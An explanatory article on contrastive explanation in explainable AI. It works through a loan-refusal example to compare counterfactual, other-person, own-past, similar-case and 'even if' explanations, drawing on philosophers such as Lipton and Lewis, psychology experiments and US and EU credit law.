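# Explaining AI Decisions by Comparison: Opposite Outcomes, Similar Cases and the User's Own Past

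## What does it mean to explain an AI decision by comparison?

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It began with the expert systems of the 1970s, some of which could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. It revived in the 2010s, as lenders and courts came to rely on models that learn their own rules from data and that even their designers often cannot follow. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), which surveys what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, treats an explanation as an answer to a "why?" question.

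Most questions about why an AI made a decision have more than one good answer. Some answers list the reasons for the decision. Others compare it with something else, such as another person's result, and explain it by the differences or similarities. These answers can differ widely, as when someone asks why a loan was refused.

Suppose that Maria applies to a bank that scores its applicants with a formula:

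score = 0.5 × income + 4 × years in the job − debt

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 40. Maria earns $60,000 a year, has spent 3 years in her job and owes $10,000. Her score is 30 + 12 − 10 = 32, so the bank refuses her. When she asks why, the bank could give her any of these answers:

- "Your income earned you 30 points, your 3 years in the job earned you 12 and your debt cost you 10, and we refuse a total of 32." This is a complete explanation, which lists all the reasons and compares Maria with nothing.
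- "Had you owed $2,000 instead of $10,000, you would have got the loan." This is a counterfactual explanation, which compares Maria with a changed version of herself.
- "Another applicant with your income and your debt got the loan, after 6 years in the job." This is an other-person contrast.
- "Another applicant, who earns $58,000, has 3 years in the job and owes $11,000, did not get the loan either." This is a similar-case explanation.
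- "A year ago, when you earned $68,000 and owed nothing, you did get a loan from us." This is an own-past contrast.

All five are true. The approved applicant scored 44 and the refused one 30, and Maria, a year ago and with 2 years in the job, scored 42. But depending on which answer she heard, she might think the problem was her debt, her short time in the job, or the drop in her pay.

### Features, facts and foils

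The formula uses three items of information about Maria, called features. Maria is the decision subject, the person about whom the system makes a decision. Commercial models can use many more features, and a full list would overwhelm most people, so somebody has to choose what to leave out. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official US guidance on credit refusals from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), advises lenders that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

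Maria's question also leaves something unsaid. She expected approval, so she wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approved her. Miller, borrowing terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls the outcome that occurred the fact and the outcome the questioner had in mind instead the foil. For Maria, the refusal is the fact and approval is the foil. A different foil would need a different answer. If she meant "why did you refuse me rather than offer me a smaller loan?", her 32 points would not help her much, because the formula doesn't use the size of the loan and the bank would have refused her any amount. Philosophers disagree about whether every "why?" implies a foil, but people often leave the foil unsaid, and whoever answers has to guess it.

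A contrastive explanation cites what makes the difference between the actual outcome and a different one. An explanation's reference point is whatever it compares the decision with. For Maria, the reference point could be the applicant with 6 years in the job or her own finances a year ago. It could also be the refused applicant, but that comparison is not contrastive because both people got the same result.

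### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Miller distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. An explanation tells Maria how the bank came to refuse her. A justification gives grounds for thinking the decision was good, and it need not describe the process that produced it. If the bank replied that people who stay in their jobs repay more reliably, it would be justifying the weight it puts on job length. That may well be true, but Maria would still not know that her debt had counted against her, or by how much.

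US credit rules require an explanation but not a justification. A lender that refuses an applicant must disclose the "principal reasons". The CFPB requires the lender to give the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the notices to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Legislators reasoned that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate. That works only if the stated reason is the real one. If a bank turned Maria down because of her sex but wrote "length of employment" on the notice, the explanation might satisfy her completely, yet it would defeat the purpose of the law. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its circulars stating that the duty to explain covers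 complex algorithms, but the duty remains in force.

Miller points out that the person who explains and the person who asks may want different things. A company that wants its customers' trust could find a persuasive answer more useful than the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) rejects persuasion as an aim for AI explanations, arguing that the person asking wants to understand the process, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct, even when it was.

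### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues for keeping the terms separate, because an explanation can have either property without the other. In its example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences.

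A comparison can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose the approved applicant with 6 years in the job also owns her home, while Maria rents. Telling Maria "We approved an applicant who owns her home" would be accurate and sound plausible, but the formula doesn't use home ownership, so buying a house would not raise her score. A faithful comparison has to cite a difference that changed the score.

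People probably can't detect this from how an explanation feels. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged how large a model's error was. In every condition they saw the features, some metrics and a feature attribution, which is a list of how much each feature raised or lowered the output. In one condition they also read an AI-written explanation of the case, and in another they read an AI-written explanation of a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong one, and these differences were well within chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 with no text to 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. The rise with the wrong text narrowly missed statistical significance, but the experiment found no reliable difference between the two texts either. *Not All Explanations are Created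 Equal* (2025) cites a small earlier study in which empty explanations similarly raised people's trust and sense of understanding about as much as real ones did.

It is still worth studying which explanations people prefer, as long as nobody mistakes preference for faithfulness. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) collected rankings of six forms of explanation from 698 people, including forms similar to each of the answers Maria might hear. The researchers assumed that the explanations were accurate, so their results show what people value in an explanation they have no reason to doubt.

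Faithfulness is easy to check in Maria's case because each feature adds or subtracts its points separately, so anyone can redo the sum. It is harder to check in more complex models, and the available tests conflict. One test keeps only the features the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays about the same. Another deletes those features and checks whether the prediction weakens. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an "open validation problem" because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, and the substitutes they use rest on different assumptions.

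Features that interact cause a further difficulty. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a refused applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, though neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives 2 to each of the interacting features, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting features alone would lower the score by the full 4. The notice would not prompt the applicant to check the record of credit use, even if that record contained a mistake. It gives a defensible account of which features contributed most to the score, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should check first.

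### Why the choice of comparison matters

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, find the same tension between blame and advice in the two best-developed ways of explaining a credit refusal. Under US law, principal reasons are the factors that weighed most heavily against applicants, including things they cannot change. A counterfactual explanation describes what would get them a different result next time. Both can be educational, but a method that looks for whatever is easiest to change may conceal that a decision largely depended on a characteristic such as race, and may leave applicants believing that they controlled the outcome.

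Even good advice can fail if following it changes more than the one number the lender varied in its formula. Maria would reach 40 points with an income of $76,000, and if the bank told her so, she might look for a better-paid job. But a new job would reset her length of employment to zero and she would lose 12 points, so she would need $100,000. If she stayed in her current job for another year, she would gain 4 points, and a raise to $68,000 would be enough. Barocas and colleagues use the same two features, income and length of employment, to make this point.

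The other answers might lead Maria to respond differently. If she heard about the applicant with 6 years in the job, she might decide to wait, and after two more years she would pass. The comparison with her own past draws attention to her lost income and new debt, and away from her job record, which has improved since last year. The comparison with the refused applicant doesn't suggest anything she could do, though she may be glad to learn that the bank treats similar people alike. In their written comments, participants in the survey by Ahn and colleagues similarly found comparisons with people who got the opposite result more actionable, and comparisons with their own past more relevant to themselves.

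The reference point can matter as much as the form. The CFPB accepts two methods of picking the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender may look for the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose that people who just pass at Maria's bank average 31 points for income and 20 for years in the job, and lose 10 for debt. Maria's largest gap is then 8 points, for job length. Suppose also that applicants as a whole average 36 points for income and 13 for job length, and lose 12 for debt. Compared with them, her largest gap is 6 points, for income. The notice would give a different main reason, although her finances and the formula are the same in both calculations.

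Language models may soon write lenders' explanations, and those explanations will also need a reference point. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a refusal that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from a credit model's output. It gives the length of the loan as the main reason, since the applicant asked for 48 months and approved applicants averaged around 18. This comparison is easy to understand, but the average is not the pass mark, so the applicant cannot tell from it how much shorter the loan would have to be. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference point close to the pass mark, because that is the standard the applicant failed to meet.

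European law tends to favour comparing a person with a changed version of themselves. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, the firm responsible must describe its procedure so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, so Maria's bank probably could not meet its duty by sending her the formula.

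Neither legal system specifies which comparison a lender must make, and Barocas and colleagues worry that lenders could use that freedom to benefit themselves. In their example, a lender that offers loans at several interest rates has to decide which loan to explain. It may tell an applicant how to qualify for the expensive one because it profits more from that loan. The applicant could follow the advice without ever learning how to qualify for a cheaper loan.

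## Why do philosophers and psychologists say that explanations are contrastive?

Every event has more causes than anyone could list. The philosopher David Lewis holds in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, but this leaves open which information to give. Maria's refusal depended on her income, her debt and her job record, but also on the bank setting its pass mark at 40 and on Maria applying. Yet nobody would tell her that she was refused because she applied. Philosophers who call explanations contrastive believe that a comparison, often unspoken, picks out the causes worth mentioning.

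### Bank robbers, apples and barns

Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, credits Alan Garfinkel with what seems to be the first developed case, in 1981, that explanations are contrastive. Garfinkel's example is the American bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". The journalist presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Garfinkel concluded that people always explain a state of affairs relative to a definite set of alternatives, and that a good answer for one set may be useless for another.

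At about the same time, Bas van Fraassen described the structure of such questions. A why-question has a topic P, the outcome to be explained, and a contrast class X, the set of possible outcomes the questioner has in mind. The full question is "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", and it presupposes that P happened and the others did not. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean "rather than throw it away" or "rather than some other fruit". Adam's hunger may answer the first question but not the second. Van Fraassen also required an answer to be relevant to the contrast, but he left relevance unanalysed. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) recounts the objection from critics that relevance is exactly what a theory of explanation should account for.

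Germund Hesslow offered a test for it. Suppose a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen and dry hay, yet most people would name only the cigarette. Hesslow's explanation is that people are comparing this barn with other barns, which he calls the reference class. A cause explains why the barn burned, relative to that class, if it meets two conditions:

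1. If the cause had been present in the other barns, they would have burned too.
2. If the cause had been absent from this barn, it would not have burned.

The cigarette meets both. Oxygen meets the second condition but fails the first, because other barns are full of oxygen and don't burn.

Hesslow's test also works on Maria's loan. We can compare her with the approved applicant who has the same income and debt but 6 years in the job. With 3 years, that applicant would have scored 32 and the bank would have refused, while Maria would have scored 44 with 6 years and the bank would have approved her. Her short time in the job therefore explains the refusal, and her debt doesn't, since the other applicant owes just as much. But the first condition has to hold for every member of the reference class. If the class also includes an approved applicant who earns $100,000, owes $10,000 and has 10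 years in the job, job length fails the test, because that person would score 52 and still be approved with 3 years. The test gives a clear result only after somebody has chosen whom to compare Maria with.

### Lewis's visit and Lipton's difference condition

Lewis gives the example of his own trip in 1979, when he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His rule is that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, if Q had happened. The Monash invitation meets this rule because it would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. His wish to see good friends does not, because he also had friends in Oxford and could have gone there for the same reason.

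Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, points out that this rule accepts causes that do not explain the contrast. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The invitation from Monash would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne over Oxford, but it would still pass Lewis's test because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. The problem is worse when the comparison is between two people. Lipton asks why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a brain disease that can follow untreated syphilis. If both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis cannot explain the difference, but Lewis's rule accepts it because it was a cause of Smith's paresis and would not have caused Jones's.

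Lipton instead proposes the difference condition, under which an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must name a cause of P that had no corresponding event in the case where Q failed to occur. Applying it involves examining what actually happened in that case, whereas Lewis's rule requires imagining a history in which Q happened. For example, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill if Jones did not have syphilis, but not if he did.

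The two rules differ in the same way in Maria's case. Lewis's rule allows the bank to cite her $10,000 debt when comparing her with the approved applicant, because the debt helped to cause her refusal and could not have caused anyone else's. The difference condition excludes the debt because the approved applicant has a corresponding one, so the bank can cite only the job record.

Lipton admits that the condition is too simple. It needs a principled account of which absences "correspond", since the fact that Cambridge did not invite Lewis does not explain why he preferred Melbourne to Oxford. It also works best with two actual cases, and some questions involve only one. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature failed to rise. The condition also doesn't settle how to handle several differences,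 especially when they have opposite effects. Compared with last year, for example, Maria has lost 4 points through lower pay and 10 through new debt, and gained 4 through another year in the job. Lipton's condition rules out citing the extra year as a reason for the refusal, but it doesn't determine whether the bank should cite the debt alone or the debt and the pay together.

### Does "rather than" only mean "and not"?

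In 1988 Dennis Temple objected that contrastive questions need no special theory. Anyone who asks "why P rather than Q?" already assumes that P is true and Q is false. So, according to Temple, the question means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary why-question about the combined fact. If he is right, contrastive explanation is not a distinct kind of explanation.

Lipton replied that the two questions call for different answers. To explain why the barn burned and did not stay standing, one would have to give all the causes of the fire, including the oxygen, and say why barns do not normally burn. People who ask why this barn burned rather than not burning don't want all that. He also argued against the idea that one explains P first and then observes that P ruled out Q, because what explains Johnson's victory in a race need not explain it relative to every rival. If Johnson runs unusually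 well at high altitude, the altitude may explain why he beat Christie but not why he beat Williams, who is also an altitude specialist.

Temple could answer that people often want only part of an explanation and that this doesn't change what they asked, but an example about the theatre makes this hard to defend. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but perhaps not why he went to *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. John Carroll, who shares Temple's view, insisted that the preference explains both. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) imagines someone who hates contemporary plays and hates older ones even more. That preference would still explain choosing *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but it would be a bizarre reason to give for going to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers concludes that we can take for granted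 that the person saw one of the two plays when we explain why they saw *Jumpers* "rather than *Candide*", but not when we explain why they saw *Jumpers* "and not *Candide*".

That seems decisive when the fact rules out the foil. For comparisons between two people, though, Temple's analysis is closer to the truth than Lipton allows. Gijsbers argues that "why did Smith rather than Jones get paresis?" contains two questions, one about each man, and that a full answer applies the same general rule twice. The same is true of Maria and the approved applicant, because the bank ran its formula once for each of them and neither result prevented the other. There are two facts to explain, although each still has its own contrast, since Maria was refused rather than approved and the other applicant was approved rather than refused.

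Maria's original question raises a different difficulty. A bank that either approves or refuses has only two outcomes, so "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" is no narrower than "why did you refuse me?" According to Miller's survey, Lipton accepted that explaining "P rather than not-P" amounts to giving all the causes of P. A contrast makes the answer shorter only if the foil is more specific than "anything but this", and a yes-or-no decision doesn't provide one. The bank has to find a more specific comparison elsewhere, such as another applicant or an earlier year.

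### Four questions, and the use of a real second case

In 2002, Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber sorted explanatory questions into four types by what they compare. Each type appears here with Maria's version of the question.

| Type | Form | Maria's version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does object a have property P? | Why did you refuse me? |
| P-contrast (between properties) | Why does a have P rather than Q? | Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? |
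| O-contrast (between objects) | Why does a have P, while b has Q? | Why did you refuse me when you approved her? |
| T-contrast (over time) | Why does a have P now, but had Q earlier? | Why did you refuse me when you approved me last year? |

The list includes the plain-fact question because Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has an unstated foil. They think people usually ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and the foil is what they expected. People also ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and then they want an unbroken causal story of how it came about. For example, a journalist who asks how the bank came to refuse Maria may not have expected any particular outcome.

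Defenders of the universal claim can always add a foil. Gijsbers reads "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?", mainly so that one theory can cover all explanations. That gives philosophers a reason to describe questions this way, but it isn't evidence that the journalist has an alternative in mind. Explaining why P rather than merely not-P requires all the causes anyway, so the journalist should get the complete explanation on either view.

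Petri Ylikoski (2007) distinguished comparing an outcome with something imagined from comparing it with something real. In a P-contrast, the foil is an outcome that the same process might have had but didn't, as when we ask why this leaf is yellow rather than blue. In the other two contrasts, both outcomes happened, but in separate processes, as when we ask why this leaf is yellow while that one is blue. Ylikoski calls the second real outcome a surrogate, because it stands in for a claim about what could have happened to the first leaf. We can look for differences between the two leaves instead of imagining a different history for the yellow one.

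Lipton uses "surrogate" in the same sense and explains why people would compare one person with another. Ideally, we would find out what made Smith ill by comparing him with himself in a world where he stayed well. That is impossible, so we compare him with Jones. With a computer model, the ideal comparison is easy, since the bank can rerun its formula with any numbers it likes for Maria. Surrogates might therefore seem unnecessary there.

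But Lipton gives surrogates a second purpose, which remains valid. The question "if Maria had got the loan, what would have been different?" has too many answers. She might have owed $2,000, or earned $76,000, or had 5 years in the job. A surrogate narrows these down by holding fixed whatever the two cases share. The approved applicant has the same income and debt as Maria, so the comparison sets both aside and leaves job length. Last year's Maria has a different income, debt and job record, so comparing her with this year's Maria sets none of them aside. How much a surrogate helps therefore depends on how closely it resembles the case being explained. Whoever picks the surrogate also decides which causes the comparison leaves out.

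### How people choose a cause

Psychologists reached similar conclusions from experiments on how people explain behaviour. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) reviews this work, much of which follows a design based on a theory by Harold Kelley. Participants read about an event, such as "John laughed at the comedian", and three further facts: whether other people laugh at this comedian, whether John laughs at other comedians, and whether he has laughed at this one before. They then say what caused the event. People who look for what makes the difference should name John as the cause if nobody else laughs, the comedian if John laughs at no others, and the occasion if he has never laughed at this one before.

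Participants' answers mostly followed this pattern, but they also depended on which answers were offered. In two studies that listed combined causes, such as something about John and this comedian together, participants named combinations 61% and 48% of the time. In two that did not offer the full list, the figures were 35% and 37%. The pattern also broke down when none of the comparisons revealed a difference, because everyone laughs at the comedian, John laughs at all comedians, and he has always laughed at this one. Dawn Iacobucci and Ann McGill re-analysed data from several of these experiments and found that the difference-seeking model fitted better than its main rival but left some of the answers unexplained.

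Hilton suggests that some participants were answering another question, about what John is like in general. He gives an example in which that question and the question of what caused the event have different answers. Paul helps Linda today. He helps almost everyone, and almost everyone helps her, but he has hardly ever helped her before. In experiments with this pattern, most participants attributed the event to the circumstances. Hilton adds that people would probably still call Paul a helpful person. Paul's character doesn't explain today's help because it was the same on the days when he didn't help her.

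These experiments supplied the comparisons, but in ordinary life people have to find their own, and psychologists have proposed that they use what they know about the normal course of things. Because people's judgments departed systematically from Kelley-style predictions, Hilton and Slugoski (1986) argue in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* that people look for an abnormal condition, one without which the event would not have happened and which is missing from the normal case. They report two experiments designed to test the idea. Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, argue that people do track which things occur together, but only within a set of events that the context selects, which they call a focal set. Oxygen never varies among ordinary barns, so it cannot make a difference there, though it could among laboratory chambers, some of which contain no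 air. Either account would explain why the cigarette seems to be the cause and oxygen doesn't.

The listener has a similar problem, because people who ask "why?" rarely name their foil. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg tested how others guess it. They wrote 15 short scenarios and divided 200 people into four groups of about 50. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. One group chose what the questioner meant: why Sally rather than Frank, why open the window rather than leave it shut, or why open the window rather than turn on the air conditioning. The other three groups never saw the question and judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

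All three judgments predicted which foils people chose, but the last predicted them best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. People seem to work out the foil by looking back from the outcome and considering what might reasonably have happened instead. The participants chose from three ready-made foils, so the result may not show how people come up with one on their own. Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the scenarios to four language models. Llama 3.1 70B matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2 (released in 2025) in 10, and two much smaller models in 6 and 5. The researchers suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil themselves.

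### Contrast as a product of conversation

These findings fit the philosophers' theory, but they also fit another, in which contrast is a by-product of people trying to be informative. Harding and colleagues begin with a speaker, a listener and what the listener already knows. Bob sees that his friend Alice has a tan and asks why. She replies, "I was just in Rome." This is a good answer if Bob can infer that Rome was sunny and that she spent time outdoors. With the same causes behind the tan, it is a worse answer if he knows it rained there all week, and it may tell him nothing if he already knew about the trip.

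The only thing their formal theory assumes about explanation is that "why" and "because" communicate that one thing depends on another, usually as effect on cause. They argue that several recognised features of good explanations, some of which earlier theories had to assume, then follow from how speakers choose informative things to say. Contrast could arise in the same way. For example, people explaining a barn fire don't mention oxygen because everybody knows it was there. On this reading, the foil indicates what the questioner doesn't know, and it need not be a hidden part of every question.

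In the experiments in *Attribution in conversational context*, speakers explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the listener knew about it, which supports the idea that the listener's knowledge matters. The result doesn't decide between the theories, since the paper presents it as support for Hilton and Slugoski's abnormal conditions. But the theories would lead Maria's bank to do different things. If every question has a foil, the bank should identify the foil and cite the difference, whereas if contrast comes from conversation, it should find out what Maria already knows. Once she knows that the other applicant has 6 years in the job, repeating the comparison would satisfy Lipton's condition but tell her nothing new.

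An explanation must cite something the outcome depended on, however well it suits the listener. Harding and colleagues do not conclude that anything that reduces surprise is an explanation. They cite an old example of a man who takes birth control pills. Hearing about the pills might make it less surprising that he isn't pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason he isn't.

Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, puts more weight on what the questioner wants done. When John leaves the dishes dirty and his roommate asks why, the question is a reproach, and John has to excuse or justify himself. Khalifa argues that requests for explanation in science similarly challenge someone's claims, and that the foil is what that person could reasonably have expected instead. If Maria's question is such a challenge, a correct account of the formula may not satisfy her, because she may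 want the bank to defend its decision.

### From human questions to AI answers

Computer scientists had met contrastive questions long before philosophers' theories reached them. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, let users ask why it had not done something else. Miller's survey added the argument that contrast should be central to explainable AI. Miller complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and drew instead on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. The first of the survey's four main findings is that explanations are contrastive. The others are that people select one or two causes from many, that citing causes works better than citing probabilities, and that explaining is a social act. Miller later built a formal model of contrastive explanation on Lipton's difference condition.

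Miller's survey states that people request only contrastive explanations and that complete ones are too great a burden. Miller argues that because people "seem to be cognitively wired" for contrast, laypeople will probably find contrastive answers more intuitive and more valuable, even when an AI model is simple enough for a complete answer to be short.

The word "only" is too strong. The same survey reports Van Bouwel and Weber's argument for plain-fact questions. The experiments on causal selection cannot show what people ask for, because the researchers chose the events that people were asked to explain. What people ask for is also weaker evidence of what benefits them than it seems, because the answer that fits a question may not be the one that helps most.

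Someone who wants to fix something has good reason to prefer a contrastive explanation to a complete one. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a full explanation, one that logically entails the smoke. It might be no use to him, because many causes of the smoke also cause the engine to run, and removing one of those could stop the car. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

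But a contrastive explanation can be so short that it leaves people knowing little about how a system works. Miller's survey describes a program that identifies arthropods in pictures. If a user asks why it labelled one a beetle instead of a spider, the program could cite the animal's six legs. That is correct, but ants also have six legs, so someone who learned only this would not know how the program tells a beetle from an ant.

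One experiment suggests that concentrating on a single contrast can get in the way of learning. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, had 340 adults look for imperfect patterns that predicted an outcome. There was more than one kind of pattern, and participants needed to find several to predict as well as possible. The contrast concerned either who acts, as in asking why Alex rather than someone else ate the cake, or what is acted on, as in asking why Alex ate the cake rather than other food. Committing to one contrast made participants less likely to discover the other patterns. They were searching for explanations rather than reading ones from a machine, so the effect may not carry over to Maria. If it did, a comparison that drew her attention to her years in the job could make her slower to notice the effect of her debt.

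Direct tests with AI systems are the better evidence, and an early one had mixed results. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied software agents that choose actions based on explicit goals and beliefs. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of that choice has six parts, while an explanation of why it took that card instead of a colleague's has two. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers and trusted the system more after reading them. However, giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

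## What kinds of comparison can an explanation make?

Unlike Van Bouwel and Weber, who classified questions, Ahn and colleagues classify answers. They sort explanations by the type of comparison (with an opposite outcome, with a similar case, or none) and by whom the person is compared with (a hypothetical self, other people, or a past self), and arrive at six forms.

| Form | Researchers' label | How it compares | With whom | How much it tells |
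|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | No comparison | Nobody | All the causes |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Opposite outcome | Hypothetical self | Minimal causes |
| Other-person contrast | Contrastive (o) | Opposite outcome | Others | Minimal causes |
| Own-past contrast | Contrastive (t) | Opposite outcome | Past self | Minimal causes |
| Brief similar-case | Case-based (hetero) | Similar case, same outcome | Others | Minimal causes |
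| Full similar-case | Case-based (homo) | Similar case, same outcome | Others | All the causes |

Their survey used these forms in several settings. A counterfactual explanation described the job and income that would have been enough for a refused loan applicant. An other-person contrast used cholesterol and blood pressure to explain why a patient was at high risk of a heart condition and the user was not. An own-past contrast explained a driver's 20-minute delay by heavy snow, which was absent on the driver's usual trips. The two similar-case forms differ only in how much detail they give. The full one describes all the relevant features of the other case, while a brief one might mention to Maria only that the bank also refused someone else with 3 years in the job.

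The labels (o) and (t) correspond to Van Bouwel and Weber's O-contrast, between two objects, and T-contrast, between two times. Miller's 2018 survey brought both contrasts into explainable AI, and Ahn and colleagues cite that survey and Van Bouwel and Weber's work. But Ahn and colleagues use the T-contrast more loosely. Van Bouwel and Weber ask about one object at two particular times, while the driver's explanation refers to "usual" travel, which summarises many trips. The driver therefore has no single usual trip to check, whereas Maria can look up what she earned and owed when she applied last year.

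### Length as a second difference

The six forms are hard to compare because they also differ in length, as the last column of the table shows. The complete explanation is long and makes no comparison, while the three forms that cite an opposite outcome are all short. If people prefer the complete explanation to the counterfactual one, they may dislike comparisons or they may want more information. Only the two similar-case forms make the same comparison at different lengths.

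Ahn and colleagues state in a note to their table that the three opposite-outcome forms deal with simple information by definition. That is true of the examples they wrote, but not of contrasts in general. Lipton's difference condition limits a contrast to the differences between two cases, but two cases can differ in many ways. Maria's income, debt and job record have all changed since last year, so an own-past contrast that listed every difference would cover everything in the bank's formula. It would be longer than the complete explanation because it would give two values for each feature.

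The classification also has no category for short explanations that make no comparison, although US lenders routinely send them. A notice that gives "length of employment" as the principal reason for a refusal states one cause without mentioning any other case, even if the lender used an average to choose that cause.

Another column in the original table describes how well each form fits what people already believe, using the terms "bias" and "variance", borrowed from statistics. The researchers expect a short explanation to satisfy people when it names the cause they had in mind and to disappoint them when it doesn't. They expect a full explanation to leave out less but risk overwhelming people. In all six rows, this column corresponds exactly to the explanation's length, so it is a prediction about the effects of length and doesn't distinguish the forms in any new way.

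### Filling the empty cells

Leaving length aside, there are six ways to combine the two possible outcomes with the three reference points. Ahn and colleagues' forms cover four of them. Here are all six for Maria:

| Compared with | Opposite outcome | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A changed Maria | "Had you owed $2,000, you would have got the loan." | "Even if you had earned $70,000, we would still have refused you." |
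| Another person | "Another applicant with your income and debt got the loan, after 6 years in the job." | "Another applicant, who earns $58,000, has 3 years in the job and owes $11,000, did not get the loan either." |
| Maria's past | "A year ago, when you earned $68,000 and owed nothing, you did get a loan." | "Six months ago, when you owed $14,000, we refused you too." |

The classification leaves out comparisons with a past self who got the same outcome. Suppose Maria also applied six months ago, with her present income, two and a half years in the job and a debt of $14,000. She would have scored 26. Hearing only that the bank refused her then too might discourage her, but if the bank gave her both scores, she would see that she had gained 6 points in six months, which a yes-or-no decision would not show.

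Some reference points don't fit any row. For example, the CFPB allows lenders to compare Maria with the average applicant when they choose principal reasons, but the average applicant is not a changed version of Maria, another person or Maria's past.

### "Even if" explanations

The other missing combination is a semi-factual explanation, which states that the outcome would have been the same even if a feature had been different. With an income of $70,000, for example, Maria would have scored 37 and still been refused. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) surveyed this form and noted that AI researchers had paid it less attention than counterfactual explanations, although cognitive scientists had studied it more.

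A method for counterfactual explanations usually looks for the smallest change that alters the outcome, and may change several features, while a method for semi-factual explanations usually looks for the largest change to one feature that leaves the outcome the same. For Maria's income, in whole thousands, the strongest semi-factual is "even if you had earned $75,000", and the counterfactual begins at $76,000. In a formula this simple, both explanations mark the same boundary. A feature that the formula ignores has no such boundary. The bank's formula ignores the loan amount, for example, so the bank would have refused Maria even if she had asked for a single dollar. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) makes such irrelevant features the basis of a separate form of explanation.

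People may draw opposite lessons from the two sides of the boundary. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) point out that a counterfactual assumes everything else stays equal, while a semi-factual prompts people to wonder what else is responsible. Someone who hears that the bank would have refused even a much smaller loan may start to suspect a poor credit score. The paper cites psychological research by McCloy and Byrne, who found that "even if" thoughts can weaken people's belief that one thing caused another and can reduce regret. Maria might therefore wrongly conclude from the $70,000 example that her pay hardly matters, when another $6,000 would get her the loan.

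According to Aryal and Keane, user studies by Kenny and Huang in 2023 found semi-factuals more useful for favourable outcomes and counterfactuals more useful for unfavourable ones. The approved applicant with 6 years in the job scored 44, so the bank could tell her that it would have approved her even if she had owed $14,000, which would show her how much more she could have owed.

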